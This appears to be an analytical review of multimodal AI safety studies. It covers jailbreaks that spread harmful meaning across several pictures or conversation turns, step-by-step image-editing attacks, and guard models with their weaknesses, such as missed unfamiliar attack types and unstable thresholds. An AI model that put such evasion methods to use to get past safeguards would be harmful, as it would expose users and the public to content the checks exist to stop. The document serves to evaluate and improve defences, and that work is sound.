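Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, built MIR-SafetyBench from 600 harmful questions, 100 each on hate speech, harassment, violence, self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the questions so that the harmful meaning depended on two to four pictures and a neutral instruction. The image model FLUX.1 drew the pictures, and software added a keyword to each. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then tried to answer, and a case passed this check only if the answer was harmful.

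The 2,676 cases cover nine relations between pictures. For each, the table gives a harmless gardening example and the attack success rate (%) for two of the 19 models tested.

| Relation | Harmless example | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal continuity | A gardener digs, plants and waters | 317 | 53.6 | 26.2 |
| Temporal jump | Bare soil, then flowers, with the middle missing | 303 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
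| Spatial juxtaposition | A seed shop and a flower bed, which the model must connect | 292 | 41.8 | 17.5 |
| Spatial embedding | A weed in a botanical display | 293 | 29.7 | 19.5 |
| Relevance | Several similar tools, with one instruction for all of them | 152 | 36.8 | 11.8 |
| Complementarity | Four quarters of one garden plan | 280 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Analogy | Pruning a rose as a guide to pruning a vine | 318 | 26.1 | 5.0 |
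| Causality | A flourishing bed, with a question about how it got that way | 280 | 46.8 | 21.4 |
| Decomposition | Separate questions about soil, seed and season that add up to a plan | 441 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that relations needing abstract, multi-step thinking are riskier, citing decomposition and causality. Decomposition has the highest rate in many of the open models. But all four commercial reasoning models, including the two in the table, had their highest rate on temporal continuity (a plain series of pictures) and their lowest on analogy (an abstract comparison). Their greater trouble with temporal continuity fits the high success rates of the hateful picture stories.

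### Stronger reasoning and greater vulnerability

Overall attack success rates ranged from 15.25% for GPT-5.1 to 87.63% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. The rates were 46.5% and 60.9% for two older open models designed for single images, and between 71.1% and 87.6% for the other 11 open models. Chen and colleagues use this gap and comparisons between related models to argue that better multi-image reasoning can increase vulnerability.

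| Less capable model | Rate (%) | More capable model | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 74.7 | Kimi-VL Thinking | 78.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.4 | Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 | GPT-4o | 69.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.8 | InternVL3-78B | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2 |

The first four pairs support the claim and the last two contradict it. Gemini 3 Pro (39.2%) and GPT-5.1 are further counterexamples. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, also found that reasoning models were measurably safer on tests that include pictures.

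Chen and colleagues acknowledge the exceptions and suggest that vulnerability rises when the puzzles are near the limit of a model's ability and falls once they become easy. Better safety training in the newest commercial models would produce the same pattern, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The selection of cases also affects the scores. Every case had already drawn a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the benchmark leaves out rewritten requests that this model refused or misunderstood. The rates therefore don't show how often rewritten requests succeed in general.

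The same selection weakens a comparison between one picture and several. Chen and colleagues tested five models on single-picture and multi-picture versions of 546 of the original questions. For every model, the attack success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points higher with several pictures, and GPT-4o's rose from 19.4% to 65.2%. But the multi-picture versions had been chosen because they worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the paper describes no similar filter for the single-picture versions, which were also worded differently.

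One of the five models, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, accepts only one picture, so the researchers joined the pictures side by side into a single file. Its rate still rose from 26.7% to 57.9%. The increase evidently doesn't require separate files. It could come from the relation between the scenes, the wording or the selection, and limiting the number of uploads wouldn't address any of these.

### Safe answers that come from misunderstanding or evasion

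DeepSeek-R1 sorted the answers without harmful content into four types:

- a correct refusal, which identifies the harm
- a harmless misunderstanding, which misses the point of the request
- an incomplete refusal, which is brief and gives no reason
- an evasion, which stays on the topic but offers nothing useful, such as general science

Correct refusals made up 87.1% of GPT-5.1's safe answers, 69% to 74% of those from the three Gemini models, and 0.4% to 10.4% of those from the open models. About 50% to 90% of the open models' safe answers were evasions. Refusals without a reason made up 62.5% of GPT-4o-mini's safe answers.

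The oldest model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, looked comparatively safe in large part because it misunderstood requests. It misunderstood 46.5% of the requests it answered safely, or about 25% of all cases. If it had understood those requests and answered them harmfully, its attack success rate would have risen from 46.5% to about 71%, close to the lowest rate among the open models built for multiple images.

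The evidence for the reasoning models is mixed. From the Instruct to the Thinking version of Kimi-VL, misunderstandings fell from about 5.4% to 2.2% of all cases and the attack success rate rose by 3.5 points, so better understanding could account for nearly all of the increase. From InternVL3-38B to Skywork, misunderstandings fell by only 1.5 points and the attack success rate rose by 3.9, so better understanding could account for less than half of the increase.

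Chen and colleagues argue that an evasive answer isn't truly safe, because a safe answer should warn the user about the danger. This standard is demanding, since an evasive answer still withholds the harmful help. The classification also depends on DeepSeek-R1 inferring from an answer whether the model understood the request. An evaluator should still be wary of evasive answers, because they give little assurance that the model will withhold harmful help when someone asks in another way.

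### Attention entropy

The researchers also looked for an internal difference between harmful and safe answers. As a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns attention weights to everything before it, including the pictures, the question and its own answer so far. If pₖ is the weight on item k and the weights add up to 1, the attention entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Low entropy means the model concentrates on a few items. With four items and natural logarithms, equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, while putting 97% on one item and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17.

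In four open models, harmful answers to requests with several pictures had lower entropy on average than safe ones. The difference appeared across many layers in the two chat models, and mainly in the early part of the output in the two reasoning models, roughly where they reason before answering. Requests with a single picture showed no clear pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model near its limits may use so much of its capacity to solve the task that too little is left for applying safety rules.

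They present this as a correlation, and other explanations are possible. Very few of these four models' safe answers were correct refusals. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, 95% were evasions or misunderstandings. The comparison is therefore mostly between specific harmful answers and vague or mistaken ones, and a model may need more focused attention to write something specific.

Answer length could also contribute, because entropy can be higher when there are more items to attend to. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's safe answers averaged 811 tokens and its harmful ones 639. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking shows the entropy difference with almost equal lengths (2,480 and 2,487), so length can't be the whole explanation. To test the proposed cause, researchers would have to change the model's attention or the puzzle's difficulty and measure whether the rate of harmful answers changed.

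### Escalation and context switch

MTMCS-Bench uses conversations with three user messages about one everyday photograph. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk:

- In escalation, the conversation starts innocently and the harmful aim becomes clear only in the third message, in light of the earlier ones.
- In a context switch, the first message states a harmful aim, and the two that follow would look ordinary on their own.

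Each unsafe conversation is paired with a safe one that differs in one message. Suppose the photograph shows hikers near a cliff edge. In the escalation pair, both versions begin with the same two questions about the scene. The last question is about safety equipment in the safe version, but in the unsafe version it suggests, given the earlier questions, a plan to cause a fall. In the context-switch pair, the last two questions are the same, but the first message is about planning a safe visit in one version and planning harm in the other. A model that judged only the newest message would treat these two versions alike.

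The benchmark uses each of its 752 photographs for both kinds of risk. Each combination has a safe and an unsafe version, and each version is presented both with the picture and as text alone, for a total of 6,016 conversations. The published count of 12,032 "dialogues" appears to be the number of distinct user messages, since each pair of safe and unsafe versions contains four.

Liu and colleagues scored 15 models, eight open and seven commercial, on intent recognition, safety and helpfulness. To test intent recognition, they asked each model to choose the user's aim from four descriptions, where guessing would score 25%, and to judge whether statements about that aim were true or false. For safety, GPT-5-mini rated the answers to each unsafe conversation from 1 to 5. When a conversation escalated from an innocent opening to a harmful request, GPT-5-mini was instructed to penalise both helping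 with the harm and refusing the opening. The researchers scored helpfulness on a similar scale, using the safe version of each conversation.

On a sample of 50 outputs, the average scores GPT-5-mini gave GPT-4.1 were within 0.04 of the human averages, though close averages can hide disagreements on individual conversations. The researchers limited every answer to 128 tokens, which may have cut off useful advice or harmful detail.

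### Missing gradual risk or mistrusting harmless users

The table gives escalation results for six models. The recognition columns show how often the model picked the right aim from the four descriptions.

| Model | Unsafe aim recognised (%) | Harmless aim recognised (%) | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8 | 92.5 | 3.40 | 3.82 |
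| GPT-4.1 | 62.7 | 90.4 | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.7 | 93.7 | 2.77 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1 | 93.7 | 2.25 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0 | 93.4 | 2.42 | 3.59 |

Qwen3-VL-32B misidentified the user's aim in 44% of the unsafe conversations and 6% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of the unsafe conversations and 23% of the harmless ones. Opus also had the highest safety score of the 15 models, while GPT-5.2 was the most helpful. None of the eight open models scored above 2.67 for safety.

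Higher safety doesn't always come with lower helpfulness. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5-mini on both, and in the context-switch conversations it had the highest helpfulness score (4.15) and tied for the highest safety score (4.50). In the same conversations, Opus scored 4.00 for safety but only 2.75 for helpfulness, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 3.57 and 2.78. Shallow or mistaken answers also lower the helpfulness scores, so they don't measure over-refusal alone.

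Models that recognised a harmful aim didn't always answer safely. GPT-4.1 identified the aim in 87.8% of unsafe context-switch conversations but scored only 2.85 for safety. In one published example, it refused the opening request and then answered follow-up questions that could serve the same purpose. The recognition test may overstate what a model would identify unprompted, since the correct description is among the options.

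The stronger models generally gave safer but often less helpful answers when they were given the photograph instead of a written description. This suggests that they use the picture when judging risk. But the text versions replace many specific objects with general categories, so the models may have been responding to the extra detail in the photographs.

### Five guardrails on one model

Liu and colleagues then added five existing defences, one at a time, to Qwen3-VL-8B:

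- Self-Exam asks the model whether its own answer is harmful and replaces it with a refusal if so.
- Immune uses a separate safety score to steer the choice of each token.
- CoT+Agg has the model reason step by step, then combines several answers.
- DPP adds a short fixed text to every request, which its developers optimised for both safety and helpfulness.
- AdaShield-Adapt adds a safety instruction chosen to suit the request.

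| Defence | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.76 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| AdaShield-Adapt | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |

DPP did best on both kinds of risk. It barely reduced helpfulness on escalation and slightly increased it on context switch. On escalation, it gave this small open model a higher safety score than GPT-5.2's. Immune barely improved safety on escalation, and on context switch it raised safety by 0.66 points but lowered helpfulness by 0.88 points.

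The researchers are less positive about DPP and AdaShield-Adapt, because recognition of the unsafe aim in context-switch conversations fell from 76.2% to 54.0% with DPP and 51.3% with AdaShield-Adapt. They conclude that such defences make the model overprotective without helping it understand the user. The helpfulness scores don't support the claim of overprotection, since the safe twins got answers about as useful as before. The fall in recognition is still a concern, because the model may be following a general instruction to be careful, which would fail in less familiar cases.

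Self-Exam is weak because its question covers only the text of the answer, so an answer that is harmful only because of the first message can pass. Developers designed these defences mainly for single requests, whereas newer guards check the whole conversation. The results come from one base model, and nobody tried to work around the defences.

### From text answers to pictures

MIR-SafetyBench gives developers of image products a reason to test whether the model that interprets requests can recognise harm that depends on connecting several pictures. It can't supply an attack success rate for generated images, because many of its harmful answers are instructions, and a picture of the same subject may be acceptable. A film still of a burglary, for example, doesn't explain how to commit one. The image generator may also fail to draw the request as the first model interpreted it, or an output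 check may block the picture.

Every case in MIR-SafetyBench also includes a written instruction on what to do with the pictures. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a check could find the harm from the pictures alone, which is the task in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*.

The photograph in MTMCS-Bench never changes, unlike the picture in multi-turn editing. When a user builds up a harmful scene through edits, the last picture usually contains what the earlier steps added, so an output check may catch it even if the chat model missed the escalation. A text model's last answer may not show what came up in earlier turns. For harm that is visible in the result, poor escalation scores could therefore overstate the risk in an image product that has a good output check.

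Context switch carries over to image generation more directly when the harm lies in the user's purpose. Suppose a user says they want to advertise a flat they don't own, then uploads a photograph and asks for brighter lighting and a tighter crop. The edited picture looks like any other property photograph, and only the first message reveals the fraud. A product may still make the edit even if its model has that message in context. In MTMCS-Bench, GPT-4.1 had the whole conversation and usually identified the user's aim, but still often helped.

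## Safeguards that judge images together and conversations as a whole

When a model detects a harmful aim but complies anyway, one remedy is to add a guard, a separate model that only classifies content as safe or unsafe. The filters in the TwoHamsters tests were also guards, but each checked a single prompt or picture. Researchers have since trained guards to classify several inputs together, or a whole conversation.

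These guards catch far more harm than older ones on tests that resemble their training data, but they do less well on unfamiliar material. Little of the evidence comes from working image generators.

### A guard for sets of pictures

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, from July 2026, covers sets of pictures without accompanying text. In one example, pictures of a man lying down, scattered pills and an empty medicine bottle together suggest an overdose. The researchers collected 1,434 harmful sets in seven categories: regulated goods, hate and extremism, violence, self-harm, gore, financial crime and sexual content.

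Language models wrote most of the harmful scenes and divided each one into clues for separate pictures. Two image generators then drew the pictures. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) checked that each picture was harmless alone and that the set was harmful. Two human annotators reviewed each set. The researchers added an equal number of harmless sets, then used 2,294 sets for training and 574 for testing.

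To prepare the training data, a more capable model wrote an analysis of each set. It listed three to five important things in each picture, connected them across pictures, and explained what the whole set implied. The researchers compressed this analysis to three sentences and trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write the sentences followed by a verdict. If x is the pictures and instructions, r the analysis and y the correct label, training minimises

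−log p(r, y | x)

so the model is penalised for giving the correct analysis and label a low probability. The resulting guard, MiShield, receives all the pictures at once, writes its analysis and answers "safe" or "unsafe".

| Guard or model | Harmful sets caught (%) | Harmless sets flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiShield | 92.0 | 9.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 6.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 18.8 | 83.6 |
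| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before this training | 44.9 | 3.8 | 70.6 |
| Baidu image moderation | 22.0 | 3.5 | 59.2 |
| Tencent image moderation | 30.0 | 16.7 | 56.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 16.4 | 3.5 | 56.4 |
| Alibaba image moderation | 10.5 | 4.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 52.4 |

MiShield missed 23 of the 287 harmful test sets and wrongly flagged 28 of the 287 harmless ones. Training more than doubled the share of harmful sets the base model caught, but raised its false alarm rate from 3.8% to 9.8%. Opus 4.6 caught slightly more harmful sets than MiShield, but flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

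The four commercial moderation services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image for them. Most of the other models caught fewer harmful sets when the images were joined. GPT-5.4's share fell from 75.6% to 58.5% and MiShield's from 92.0% to 70.0%, although Llama Guard 4's rose slightly, from 5.6% to 9.4%. Joining images is an easy way to reuse an existing filter, but the most accurate models lost much of the benefit of checking the images together.

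The researchers give few details about where the harmless sets came from. Most of the harmful images were AI-generated, so if many of the harmless sets contain photographs, MiShield could have learned to rely on that difference.

It is also unclear how much the written analysis helps. The researchers report that accuracy drops from 91.1% to between 88.0% and 90.8% when they leave out parts of the training text. But they describe this as a test of the 4-billion-parameter model, and 91.1% is the 8-billion-parameter model's score. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.6% with the full text, which is lower than every score reported for the shortened text.

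MiShield sometimes flags harmless image sets and sometimes misses harmful ones. It interpreted a meat stall and some anatomical models as a trade in human remains, and green objects packed in straw as landmines. It also mistook a set about packaging drugs for one about sweets. Some of the dataset's labels are open to dispute. The dataset labels the meat stall with model organs as harmless but a butcher's counter with men examining mannequins as harmful, and MiShield gave the opposite verdict both times. In a separate check of 200 test sets, human annotators agreed with MiShield's verdict on 88%.

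To test MiShield on unfamiliar cases, the researchers left some harm categories out of its training. It was 86.7% accurate on these categories, and its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 2.0. The untrained base model was only 63.5% accurate, so MiShield evidently learned more than a list of known harms.

The researchers designed MiShield for sets of pictures that people post on social media and didn't test it on image generation. In multi-image composition, the user also supplies a set of pictures, but the instruction determines what the generator does with them. A photograph of a man and one of a medicine bottle could become a pharmacy advertisement or a picture of an overdose. MiShield doesn't receive the instruction, so it can't distinguish these requests.

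### A guard for mixed requests to video generators

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on requests meant for generators that make video with sound. Its 11,024 harmful requests cover all 11 ways of combining two or more of text, images, audio and video. In 1,450 of them, each input is harmless on its own. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless inputs, and the other 2,350 contain only harmful inputs.

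The table compares the percentage of harmful requests caught by three guards that can read all four kinds of input: Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model; GuardReasoner-Omni, an existing guard; and PerceptGuard, which the researchers built.

| Inputs in the request | Requests | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8,849 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Three | 1,500 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 91.9 |
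| Four | 675 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 95.9 |
| All | 11,024 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 86.1 |

Both existing guards caught fewer requests as the number of inputs rose, but the mix of attacks also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra inputs. In a controlled test that added harmless inputs to the same harmful one, Qwen3-Omni's detection rate fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73% to 56%.

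This weakness differs from compositional harm because the guard would often have caught the harmful input if it had checked that input alone. An image product that accepts several photographs therefore needs to check each one separately as well as all of them together.

PerceptGuard's training addresses both weaknesses through rules about how the risk of a whole request should relate to the risk of its parts. Let rᵢ be the risk score of input i alone and r_J the score of the complete request. Training penalises the guard when it breaks one of these rules:

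- If the inputs are harmless alone but harmful together, r_J must be at least 0.2 above the highest rᵢ.
- If exactly one input is harmful, r_J may be at most 0.05 below that input's score.
- If the inputs and the whole request are all harmless, r_J may be at most 0.05 above the highest rᵢ.

Suppose two pictures have risk scores of 0.1 and 0.3 on their own. If they are harmful together, the request should score at least 0.5, so a score of 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.1. If they are harmless together, the request should score no more than 0.35. The guard uses the separate scores only during training. After that, it processes the whole request once and gives a risk score without an explanation, which saves time.

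These rules account for about a third of the improvement. With ordinary safe and unsafe labels, the guard caught 71.4% of the harmful requests. The rules raised this figure to 76.2%, training the guard to write explanations raised it to 82.2%, and training the guard to recognise types of attack raised it to 86.1%. PerceptGuard's lead may come partly from familiarity, because its training data has labels for the same kinds of combined harm and attack as the benchmark. On openly harmful requests, it did no better than GuardReasoner-Omni (85.4% against 85.9%).

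PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24.00% for GuardReasoner-Omni and 10.18% for Qwen3-Omni, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. The gap with Qwen3-Omni is only nine requests and could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the requests on four generators. The three that were openly released produced the intended harm in 73% to 92% of the requests tested, and Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, did so in 34%. Seedance appears to have refused about 39% of the requests, judging by the total number of outputs, which would mean that more than half of the videos it made were harmful.

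Human experts judged all 32,592 outputs because three AI judges were unanimous on only 62% of them and sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. An automated output check could miss such harm too.

The researchers tested the guards separately from the generators, so the results don't show how many harmful videos PerceptGuard would prevent. If it tends to miss the requests that generators carry out most successfully, it would prevent a smaller share of harmful videos than its 86.1% detection rate suggests.

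### Re-reading the whole conversation

The simplest way to judge a conversation is to give the guard all of it. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, does this for conversations in which the user supplies pictures and the model answers in text. Its guard keeps no running score between turns and checks the whole conversation from the beginning each time.

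The guard receives the policies in force, every message, and the user's images, numbered in order. It outputs separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, with the policies each has broken and the reasons. An unsafe verdict on either can serve as an alert, but the tests use complete conversations, so they don't show how early an alert would come.

The training and test data began with 756 harmful conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. An automated attacker produced the harmful ones against two models, and the harmless ones came from an existing dataset. Edited versions brought the total to 4,484 conversations. On the 330 test conversations, LLaVAShield caught 91.8% of harmful users and 87.6% of harmful assistant replies. GPT-5-mini caught 60.6% and 64.3%, and Llama Guard 4 caught about 8% and 17%.

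LLaVAShield raised no false alarms on the 160 harmless users and three on the 201 harmless assistants. The test was probably easy, because the harmless conversations came from a different source than the harmful ones, and most of the other models also flagged few or none of them.

On VLGuard, an outside test that pairs pictures with text, LLaVAShield caught 98.7% of the harmful items, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. GPT-5-mini caught 76.8% of the harmful items and flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. A company that relied on the first test could badly underestimate how often LLaVAShield would interrupt ordinary users.

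LLaVAShield adapts well when the rules change. Huang and colleagues took 50 conversations that both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had flagged and removed the relevant policies from the list, which made "safe" the correct verdict. LLaVAShield classified all 50 as safe, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30% of them and the assistant in 34%. LLaVAShield's training included similar policy changes, which probably helped.

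### Carrying risk from one turn to the next

A stateful guard stores some information after each turn and uses it at the next. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested one on text conversations in July 2026. It tracks three signals:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, using a stored numerical representation of the user's first stated aim.
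- Disclosure measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place, using a stored list of details.
- Compliance measures whether the assistant's refusals are becoming less common, using its recent replies.

The disclosure signal shows how small pieces can add up. Each detail has a weight from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. For a single person, let w be the total weight of the details revealed so far, w_max the total for all the details on the list, and a the share of listed details revealed. Then

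disclosure = (w ÷ w_max) × a²

Suppose the list has four details, with weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. If the assistant reveals them in that order, the signal rises from 0.004 to 0.05, 0.28 and then 1. Squaring makes the signal rise slowly at first and steeply as the profile nears completion.

In the simplest version, the guard scales each signal from 0 to 1 and combines them:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

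It issues a warning at a score of 0.45, so a complete profile is enough to trigger one. The formula is easy to understand, but it did little better than chance on the researchers' own test with five types of attack. In a comparison of real conversations, it usually scored harmless ones higher than attacks, because ordinary users also change the subject.

Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. At each turn it receives eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the reply and the score from an existing single-message filter. It uses them to update its stored internal state and estimate the probability that the conversation is unsafe. The guard raises an alert as soon as this probability reaches a threshold, which can happen before the conversation ends.

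### The transfer test

The researchers trained CRA-Net on artificial eight-turn conversations, then tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages. They reported each guard's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen ordinary chat. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance.

| Guard | AUROC | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
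| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 | Full conversation |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | Stored state and the new turn's signals |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 | Full conversation |

CRA-Net's training on artificial conversations carried over to some extent, since it ranked the attack first in about 92% of pairs. Good results on the artificial test didn't guarantee good results on human-written attacks, as shown by Llama Guard 3, which had scored 0.996 on the artificial test. Qwen3Guard, an existing guard that wasn't trained on the researchers' data, did best. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer a stored risk score over a good guard that reads the whole conversation.

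The attacks and ordinary chats also came from different collections, so a guard could have separated them partly by style or subject.

AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed guard needs one. At the threshold chosen on the artificial conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 16.2% of the ordinary chats.

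The corresponding false-alarm rate listed for Qwen3Guard is 100%, which can't be correct if its AUROC is 0.997. A guard that had to flag every ordinary chat to catch 90% of attacks could have an AUROC of at most 0.95. Anyone choosing between these guards would need to remeasure their false-alarm rates.

A stable threshold was also hard to find for a variant of CRA-Net trained to ignore differences between types of attack. A threshold of 0.476 flagged every chat in a sample of ordinary conversations, while 0.492 flagged none of 1,000. The researchers recommend 0.492 and report that it caught every artificial attack. But they also report that 0.476 caught only 90%, and raising a threshold can't catch more attacks in the same test. Even if the recommended setting works as reported, a small change in how users write could make it unreliable.

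CRA-Net was much weaker on types of attack missing from its training. When the researchers trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.63. For prohibited requests split into harmless-looking questions, it was 0.34, which means CRA-Net usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than attacks. Of the five types, these split requests are the most similar to spreading a request for a picture over several turns.

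### Conversations that produce pictures

The LLaVAShield and CRA-Net results concern systems that answer in text. The hateful-story experiments are more direct evidence for image generation because a general-purpose model caught most of the harmful series from the conversation so far. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, found that over 60% of their step-by-step cases got past the safeguards of four image services (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro), compared with 14% for other methods. Asking the model to examine the expected picture first stopped over 95% of the step-by-step cases.

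Neither text-based guard would transfer easily to multi-turn editing. LLaVAShield's input format includes the user's images and the assistant's text, but not images the assistant generates, which are often the best evidence of what a series of edits is leading to.

CRA-Net's signals have a similar gap. The disclosure signal comes from the assistant's written replies, which may be empty when the reply is a picture. Refusals may arrive as error codes from a filter, so a count based on the assistant's wording would miss them. The drift signal could rise when a user moves from a birthday card to a holiday poster, but barely change when a user requests a harmful edit in a few bland words. A stateful guard for image products would need to record what each picture contains and how it changed, and tests on real edits would need to show that these records help.

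### Delay, false alarms and privacy

The next table compares the four new guards. Their false-alarm rates come from different collections of harmless material, so the table doesn't rank them.

| Guard | Carried between turns | False alarms | Unfamiliar cases | Setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiShield | Nothing | 9.8% of picture sets | 86.7% accuracy on new categories | Existing picture sets |
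| PerceptGuard | Nothing | 8.55% of mixed requests | Caught 99.1% on a second benchmark | Requests for video generators |
| LLaVAShield | The whole conversation | 0% of users on its own test, about 35% of items on VLGuard | Caught 98.7% on VLGuard | Chats with text answers |
| CRA-Net | Risk signals and internal state | 1.8% of chats, while catching 20.7% of attacks | Average AUROC of 0.63 on new attack types | Text chats |

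Delay depends on how much a guard reads and writes. MiShield writes three sentences before its verdict, and LLaVAShield normally writes an explanation for each side of the conversation. PerceptGuard avoids the delay of writing by giving a score directly. LLaVAShield could probably skip its explanations too, since removing them changed its overall scores by less than two points.

Repeatedly re-reading a long conversation takes a lot of computation. If a guard reads the whole history after each of 20 equally long turns, it processes 210 turns in total (1 + 2 + … + 20), compared with 20 if it reads each turn once. Reusing earlier computation can reduce this work, but every image in the history adds to it.

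Using a stored summary should be faster than rereading the whole conversation, but CRA-Net's test version gained little speed from it. The network itself took only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. Calculating its signals took 73 milliseconds per turn at that length and 1,743 milliseconds at 128 turns, because the software recalculated them over the whole history. Llama Guard 3 processed an eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds, so the stateful method was hardly faster. The researchers say Qwen3Guard takes more than a second per conversation, but their timing results don't include it. Even a second may be acceptable in an image product, where users already wait for the picture.

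A safeguard that checks pictures together must also choose which ones to combine. A conversation with ten pictures has 45 pairs. At MiShield's false-alarm rate, checking every pair would almost certainly flag at least one harmless pair if the errors were independent. Checking all ten pictures at once avoids this, but a harmful picture could be harder to detect among the harmless ones, as it was in the video-generator tests. A product could limit the joint check to the pictures that influence the current request, if it can identify them.

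False alarms matter most when harmful requests are rare. If one picture set in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of MiShield's alerts would be correct. At that rate, an alert justifies a slower, more careful check but not an automatic refusal. Mishra and colleagues propose a similar sequence for conversations, in which the system first asks the user to clarify, then adds confirmations or switches to a stricter model, and ends the session only if the risk continues.

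None of the four studies measured the effect on privacy. MiShield and PerceptGuard need only the current image set or request, while LLaVAShield needs the full conversation, including the user's photographs. A chat product usually keeps this history anyway to continue the conversation, but sending it to another company's guard gives a second organisation access to it.

CRA-Net can run on the operator's own computers and doesn't need to store the full text, but it does store a disclosure list that links named people to details such as their employer, location and contact information. This list could be more revealing than the original messages, because it gathers details that were scattered across them. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the list at the end of each session, but CRA-Net would then miss a request that a user spreads over several sessions.

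## Failures and safety testing in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok image products

Researchers tested most of those guards outside working image products. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, more direct evidence comes from the companies' safety documents and from public failures. OpenAI has published detailed results for its image safeguards, but its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no separate results for multiple input pictures or multiple turns. Google's cards for its recent image models contain no safety figures. The best-known failures of 2026 involved a text prompt in ChatGPT and edits of supplied photographs in Grok, so they provide little evidence about whether combining pictures or extending a conversation weakens safeguards.

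### OpenAI's results by type of harm

OpenAI's current image generator is Images 2.6, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The figures below are for the previous two versions, so they may not describe the current product.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the version's two models. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes prompts that led to safe pictures and gives the share of the rest that got past the safeguards.

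| Category | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe picture shown (%) | Share of the rest that got through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 4.7 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 6.2 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 21.9 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 6.4 |

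The safeguards did far better on sexual content than on wrongdoing, where more than a fifth of the remaining prompts got through. This fits the earlier findings that picture filters work best on nudity and that detectors often miss pictures that are dangerous because of what they help someone do. The wrongdoing figure is imprecise because the published percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, only seven of which produced an unsafe picture that reached the user. It could also understate missed harm, since some of the blocked prompts might have led to safe pictures.

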